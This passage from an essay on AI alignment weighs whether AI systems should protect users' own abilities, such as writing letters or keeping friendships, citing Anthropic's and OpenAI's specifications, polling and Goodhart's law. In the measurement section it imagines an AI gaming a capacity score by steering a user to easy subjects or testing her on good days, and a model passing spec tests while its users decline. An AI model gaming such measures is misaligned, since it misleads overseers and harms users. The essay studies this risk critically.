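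The voters also had to choose between paired statements. In one pair, 73 per cent preferred a statement that AI should not replace meaningful relationships and that children deserve extra protection, while 15 per cent preferred to let AI serve as a tutor, coach or companion if users want it. Neither statement fit the view that children need strict rules but adults should be free to choose. The institute's summary gives no result for the principle on enfeeblement, and reports no question about whether an AI should refuse an adult who knows what she is giving up. So the poll offers some support for including family and friendship in an alignment target, but none for enforcing them against an informed adult's wishes.

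Anthropic's text mostly protects a person's own later judgement, but it also includes some views about what is good for people. Askell and colleagues write that Claude can avoid imposing its own idea of the good by drawing on what people have long understood about being a positive presence in someone's life. They count "encouraging genuine connection" and support for a person's growth as real care, and isolation as corrosive. This is a modest version of Aristotle's and Nussbaum's views on friendship. Someone who had chosen solitude after careful thought would find it slightly presumptuous, though Claude would probably still answer their question.

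OpenAI's idea of agency is narrower. It covers the abilities people need to form a judgement and act on it, much like practical reason on Nussbaum's list, and leaves people to decide how to use them. A woman who understood her situation and chose to delegate fully would have exercised her agency, even if she never wrote another letter.

The designs differ in who decides what to protect. If the developer sets a floor or a weight, the AI enforces the developer's view of which capacities matter, while a waiver or a test of reflection leaves the final decision to the person. A limit on germ-line changes doesn't restrict most parents at first, but whoever writes it has to decide which human traits are worth keeping in the population, and few people would want the same limit on an edit that prevented cystic fibrosis.

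### Measuring capacity badly

The scores in the example were made up, but a real AI would have to estimate them. Suppose it scores the woman's capacity under shared work at 4 when it is really 6. With a floor of 5, the AI now withdraws its help, and her score for what she wants falls from 8 to 4. With a weight on capacity, shared work, which is really the best compromise, doesn't score highest at any weight, and the AI switches from full delegation to no help once w passes 6/7.

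It isn't obvious what the AI should measure. Spelling and fluency are easy to score, but what matters is knowing what a bereaved friend needs to hear, which is much harder to score. An AI required to maintain a user's fluency could give her ten minutes of exercises a day and still write to her friends for her, so that she passed every test while losing the habit of thinking about her friends.

The problem gets worse if the AI's success depends on the score. A measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target, an observation known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. A tutor paid by exam results may teach to the exam. An AI trained to keep her score above 5 could steer her towards subjects she finds easy, or test her on days when she is rested.

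Developers test their models against their specifications. In March, OpenAI published a set of scenarios that check whether a model behaves as the Model Spec describes. Tests like these cover what the AI writes in a given situation, not what happens to the user over five years. A model could do well on every scenario about agency while its users got steadily worse at managing without it. To detect this, the company would need something closer to a long trial with real letter writers.

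An AI that monitored people's abilities would also create a record of their decline. Employers, insurers and anyone selling products to people who were becoming forgetful would find that record useful. The declaration's signatories want to forbid AI from exploiting data about users' mental states. That would rule out some of the worst uses, but someone would still have to collect the data for a floor on people's abilities to work.

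Waivers and tests of reflection still need measurement, though it can be less precise. If the AI tells the woman that she has lost most of her ability when she is only out of practice, she may sign the waiver because she thinks it is too late to bother. The AI would do better to let her try a letter and judge for herself.

### Locking in the list, or the loss

A list of protected capacities written today is likely to include some that many people will give up without much regret and omit some that will later be at risk. A list written in 1950 might have included neat handwriting, mental arithmetic and finding one's way with a paper map, which many people have since let go. It would probably have omitted the ability to read for an hour without checking a screen, because nobody was in danger of losing it.

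The simplest precaution is to make the list of protected capacities easy to change. Askell and colleagues call their text "a perpetual work in progress" and expect that parts of it will later look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong". OpenAI has revised its Model Spec many times since 2024. A developer could also give each capacity an expiry date, so that someone would have to argue for it again every few years.

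Revising the text wouldn't undo its effects on the people who have lived under it, though. After twenty years with a floor, the users reviewing it would always have written their own letters, and they might well want to keep the floor for that reason. After twenty years of full delegation, the users would never have written a letter, so they wouldn't be impartial judges either.

The two mistakes still differ in how hard they are to undo. If the floor turns out to be pointless, the company can remove it, and the woman can delegate everything the next morning. If full delegation turns out to have been a mistake, she needs months of practice to recover, and a society in which nobody writes would first have to find people who could teach it. This is a reason to protect when the evidence is unclear and the protection burdens people little. It doesn't hold for every case, because delay can also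 be irreversible, as when people die while an AI waits for better evidence about a treatment.

Under OpenAI's March account, a model acting on someone's behalf should try to avoid steps that can't be undone and keep its actions in proportion to the task. This guidance covers side effects in general, but a developer could extend it to the loss of human abilities that take years to recover. According to Mowshowitz, the October version lets users explicitly override the guidance. He regretted the change, although the answer he got from an AI model was that it made no practical difference.

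A default seems right for letters. It may be too weak for the simulation case, because the voters would explicitly ask the AI to make the move permanent, and that request would override a default. Anyone who agrees with Mill that a person can't validly sign away all future freedom would have to protect the exit with a hard rule. The declaration's principle on lock-in wouldn't cover this case. It forbids AI development to "irreversibly limit our agency over our future", where "our" means humanity's, and a few thousand people could move into a simulation without limiting anyone else.

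Such a rule could be narrow enough to allow fixed terms without an exit, as long as the AI kept members able to understand the choice between staying and leaving when each term ended. The company could revise the rule if years of experience showed that having a way out only made people miserable. If the AI had let the first members give up both the exit and the ability to think about leaving, nobody inside could ask for a revision.
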